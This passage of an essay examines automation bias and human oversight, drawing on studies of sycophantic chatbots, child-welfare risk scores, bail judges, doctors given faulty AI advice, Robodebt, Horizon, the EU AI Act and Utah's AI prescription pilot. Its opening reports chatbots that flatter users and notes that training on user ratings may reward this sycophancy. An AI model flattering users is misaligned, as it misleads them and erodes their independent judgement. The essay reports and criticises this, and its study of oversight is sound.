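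The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how they might see it. This suggests that a chatbot could argue the other side without declaring the user wrong, by asking how the other person would describe what happened.

Users may not appreciate being asked. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They may not be knowingly choosing flattery, since people who believe they are in the right naturally take agreement as a sign of good judgement. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers who train models on user ratings could be rewarding sycophancy.

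With factual advice, too, the more useful design can be the less popular one. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study rated all three interventions as less helpful than ordinary advice, including the disclaimer that may have improved their decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search engine, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A company that chooses between designs by asking users which they prefer may well reject the one that helps them catch the system's mistakes.

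### Developers' written rules

Anthropic trains its AI model Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which says that Claude should not flatter people or try to make them depend on it. The document allows reliance that a user would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write. It also says that people can reasonably trust sources they can't check, such as a good encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and they would trust it less if it weren't.

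That last condition resembles discrimination, but applies to whole sources instead of single answers. Someone could meet the condition by trusting Claude for sound reasons and still accept every mistake Claude makes.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version included a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions, avoid steering them toward an agenda, and offer criticism where appropriate. Under the Spec, models should also avoid being sycophantic.

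Anthropic and OpenAI want much the same behaviour but describe the goal differently. Anthropic's rule about reliance depends on what users would endorse if they thought about it, which a model has to estimate. OpenAI's principle concerns what the model does in the conversation, which is easier to observe. Both documents are statements of intent, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to them. It promises to be open about such failures, for example in the reports it publishes on its models.

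Cheng and colleagues' method can test part of these rules, because it measures whether a model endorses behaviour that most people would criticise. But a model could pass the test by being disagreeable, and its users might be no better at spotting its errors. An evaluation therefore has to include users and check whether they keep their independent judgement.

Testing a model alone can be very misleading about how well people will do with its help. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used whatever resources they normally would.

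A developer could test how independently people judge a model's answers by giving them questions with known answers and recording what they think before and after they consult the model. Some of the model's answers would have to be wrong, preferably real mistakes it had made before. The developer could then report the model's accuracy and how often people followed its right and wrong answers. These results would show if a new version was more accurate but people caught fewer of its remaining errors. Repeating the test after a few months of use, with some questions to answer unaided, would show whether people were also losing the ability to check the model's answers.

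## How workplaces and institutions can let people overrule a machine

A nurse who notices that a dosing program has recommended ten times the right amount may have to phone a pharmacist, keep a patient waiting and explain in writing why she departed from the recommendation. If she overrules the program and turns out to be wrong, her manager will know that it was her decision, but if she follows a wrong recommendation, she can say that the program made the mistake. A better screen would not reduce the extra work or her risk of being blamed.

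Her employer also decides how much time she has. A benefits caseworker who must get through 100 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can check at most 28 of them, however well the program presents its evidence.

### Child-welfare workers and a miscalculated score

Some of the best field evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began giving its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the program labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

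The county later discovered that the program had calculated some scores from wrong data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the correct scores for 11,802 referrals. Workers investigated 66% of all families labelled mandatory, but 57% of those the program had labelled by mistake. They also caught some scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

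Workers could have produced these results without noticing the fault. Someone who ignored the score and relied on the phone call and the family's records would also investigate fewer low-risk families. The "right" score was only the program's prediction from correct data. Workers still investigated most of the families the program had flagged by mistake, compared with about 45% of referrals overall. They may have investigated some of these families because of the flag, although many probably had correct scores that were nearly as high.

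De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could see the original records, had time to read them, and had learned to do the job before the score existed. The last advantage disappears as those workers leave. By 2024, the county had also changed the procedure so that families with the highest and lowest scores got a default decision, depending on the children's ages, and the worker saw a "high-risk" or "low-risk" label instead of a number (Allegheny County, 2024). Supervisors can override the default and regularly do, but a worker who sees only the label can't tell whether a family barely qualified for it.

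Two later randomised trials suggest that such scores can help. In *Better Together?* (2025), child injuries fell by 29% when workers had access to an algorithm. The workers seem to have benefited from looking more carefully at other information, because they focused their investigations on children at greater risk of harm regardless of the algorithm's prediction. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials show the value of workers and scores together, but because neither planted wrong scores, they don't show how often people caught the algorithm's mistakes.

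### Judges who overrule risk scores

The evidence on human overrides is less encouraging for bail judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a large US city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, but were free to disagree. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

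To evaluate these overrides, the researchers had to separate a judge's skill from her leniency, since a judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested again. They therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate those outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

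On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges had about as much experience as their colleagues but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money. The weaker judges put more weight on race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

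The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The hotline workers had more information, which may be one reason their overrides look better. The studies also used different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly compared decisions with a corrected score, while Angelova and colleagues compared them with what defendants did. The bail study is still a strong objection to encouraging overrides indiscriminately, and an employer that wants good overrides needs to know who makes them well.

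### Blame for going against a recommendation

Kentucky's courts are a rare case where the effect of a recommendation can be separated from the effect of the information behind it. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares how decisions changed for defendants just below and just above the high-risk threshold. The recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in these marginal cases, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels.

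The accuracy account does not easily explain this result, because the recommendation added no new prediction. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the state's recommendation can share the blame if that person commits a crime. This is close to the obedience account, but she did not measure how responsible judges felt, and some may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state now wanted.

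In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Public scrutiny of this kind exposes judges to blame only for mistaken releases. If a defendant released against a recommendation commits another crime, it may be reported in the newspaper, but nobody can identify the detained defendants who would have behaved.

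Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they already prefer. In interviews reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large US courts cited scores selectively to justify harsher conditions. They weren't deferring to the machine, although their written reasons might suggest that they were.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Field studies can't easily show how people respond to a specific error, so researchers have planted errors in the advice given for simulated medical cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate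 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. That loss combines the harm done by bad advice with the missed benefit of good advice, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases and no group worked without advice. The trial also can't show that training was useless, because every participant had received it.

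A Spanish experiment handled the first problem better. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system suggested diagnoses throughout, but in some consultations the doctor couldn't see them. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if it was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Doctors evidently make many of the AI's mistakes even when they can't see its suggestions. The 17-point gap is therefore a better estimate of harmful deference than 55.8%, though with so few cases it could be due to chance. Overall, the visible suggestions helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those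 with hidden ones.

Checking an AI's answer can also mislead doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then read an AI's answer with its sources, rate whether each source supported the answer, and answer again. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the results differed greatly depending on whether the doctor thought a source supported the AI's answer.

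| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The effort account explains little of this, since the doctors had to examine every source. The accuracy account explains more, because apparent support from a textbook or guideline is a good reason to change one's mind. But doctors rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The bottom row is also based on only 48 decisions.

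Clinicians differ in how readily they follow bad advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI but more when it was right. An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, suggests that experience helps. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

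All these clinicians knew that no patient would suffer. They might take more care on a ward, just as the image-labelling workers conformed less when they thought their decisions mattered. But they would also have less time, and the hospital might ask why they had ignored its software.

### Robodebt and Horizon

In two public scandals, people recognised that a computer was wrong but could not get anyone to act. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would put her income at A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the system would calculate that she owed money. She would then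 have to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

The government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had written to the head of her department in 2017 to say the debts were wrong, but the scheme had continued. Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against his rulings, which were not published, and it kept raising debts by the same method, so people could win their own cases without affecting anyone else's.

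The obedience account may describe staff who had doubts but carried on, since they worked in a hierarchy that told them the scheme was lawful, but fear for their jobs would also explain this. Most of the people who paid weren't obeying the computer in Milgram's sense. Some presumably believed the government's figures were correct, as the accuracy account would suggest. Others lacked the payslips or couldn't face a dispute, which fits the situational account.

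The British Post Office scandal involved more direct coercion. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, into branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. Bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing, and the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay it. The software gave them no way to record a disputed shortfall, so they had to phone a helpline, where staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called for help 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and when he lost in 2007 he also had to pay £321,000 in costs.

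Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. Sir Wyn Williams, who led the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of his report, published in 2025, that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

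Subpostmasters who paid under threat of prosecution had not come to trust Horizon, so teaching them about automation bias would not have helped. The situational account fits them best. The accuracy account fits some of the investigators, lawyers and jurors, who may have believed the figures. It may also fit subpostmasters who began to doubt themselves after hearing that they were the only ones. In Milgram's laboratory, participants found it easier to stop after seeing two fellow teachers refuse, but the helpline's reassurance about Horizon kept subpostmasters from learning of colleagues who also disputed its figures.

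### Remedies and the evidence for them

Employers could respond to these failures in several ways, but researchers have tested few of them on people who use AI at work.

| Remedy | Main support |
|---|---|
| A named person who can stop the system | Analogy with aviation |
| No penalty for reasonable overrides | Indirect field evidence that blame matters |
| Planted errors with feedback | Airport security practice and puzzle experiments |
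| Independent first judgements | Randomised trials, with mixed results |
| A colleague whose job is to dissent | Analogy with Milgram's rebellious peers |
| Appeals by the people affected | Public inquiries |

Airlines learned from accidents in the 1970s that junior crew members could notice a danger without managing to stop the captain. They began training captains to invite challenges and crews to state concerns plainly. A hospital could name a pharmacist on each shift who may suspend the dosing program without asking a manager. Taylor's case suggests that this person needs the authority to act, because Taylor had expertise and persistence but could only report her concerns to her superiors. Nobody appears to have run a trial of this arrangement with AI advice.

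The Kentucky and election studies give a reason to protect people who overrule a machine, but neither tested such protection. It would also shield the bail judges whose overrides were no better than chance. An employer could ask whether an override was reasonable given what the person knew, and apply the same test to agreement. If a manager reviews only overrides, agreeing with the program is safer. If she reviews a random 10% of all decisions, a nurse who accepts a tenfold overdose is as likely to have to explain herself as one who rejects a correct dose. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite older research in which accountability reduced automation bias, so employers should change what people answer for rather than remove accountability.

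Institutions can plant errors to test whether reviewers are still checking. Airport security software already inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and tells screeners when they miss one. A hospital could add a few wrong doses for invented patients to a nurse's queue. Ten planted errors would reveal little about one nurse, because someone who catches seven of them might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Results for a whole ward would be more informative.

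People might also learn less from the feedback than one would hope. Pay and feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but their puzzles had clearer answers than medical evidence gives. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of an effective drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classed as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective for those patients. Their extra doses may have produced the recoveries that seemed to confirm the AI's classification. A hospital that plants errors can avoid this problem by telling people directly which recommendations were wrong.

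The most rigorously tested measure is asking people for their judgement before showing them the machine's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis first, while others diagnosed the case themselves and then consulted it. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who diagnosed first scored 75% initially and 82% after consulting the AI. The two groups' final scores did not differ reliably overall, though seeing the AI's analysis first led to better final diagnoses and next steps. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial can't show which order would help doctors catch them.

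The AI wasn't independent either, and apparently drew on the doctor's answers when the doctor went first. In a sample of those cases, its supposedly separate list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have finished.

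The same issue arises with a second human reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and work independently, together they catch 84%, since both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the second signs whatever the first has signed, they still catch 60%. An official dissenter could help prevent this, but colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to make them. Milgram's rebels were more credible because their objections seemed sincere.

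Appeals give a say to the people affected, who often know the most about their own case. Robodebt shows that successful appeals must also lead to changes beyond the individual case. When a tribunal finds a fault in the method, the agency should have to publish the ruling, suspend the method and recheck everyone else it affected. The agency should also have to prove that a debt is owed, because few people can audit a government's software.

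### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, already contains some of these ideas. It applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

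The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks, and tell people when a system helps make decisions about them.

Awareness is the weakest of these requirements. Explaining automation bias reduced errors in Skitka's flying task, but most remained, and the trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse with faulty advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the law's division of responsibility between providers and deployers doesn't match the causes of the bias. A software company can add a warning and a stop button, but it can't make a hospital give nurses enough time or stop it from blaming them. The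 duty to provide "necessary support" could cover both time and protection from blame if regulators read it broadly. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start them on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them shortly before that date. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some used in employment, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws.

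### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which human review decreases as a system builds up a record. In October 2026 the state began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

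| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The plan makes sense for a treatment with modest risks. It calls for the most review where people know least about the system, and saves physicians' time if the AI does well. But 100 patients may be too few to reveal rare problems. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Even after 500 patients without a serious mistake, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

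These figures also assume that the physician notices every mistake. In Dratsch's experiment, the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and radiologists then accepted many wrong ones. A physician who has approved 90 sensible acne prescriptions in a row may only glance at the next one. A high approval rate could therefore mean that the AI is reliable or that the physician has stopped checking carefully. Before moving to the next stage, Utah could add some unsuitable prescriptions for fictitious patients and see how many the physicians reject.
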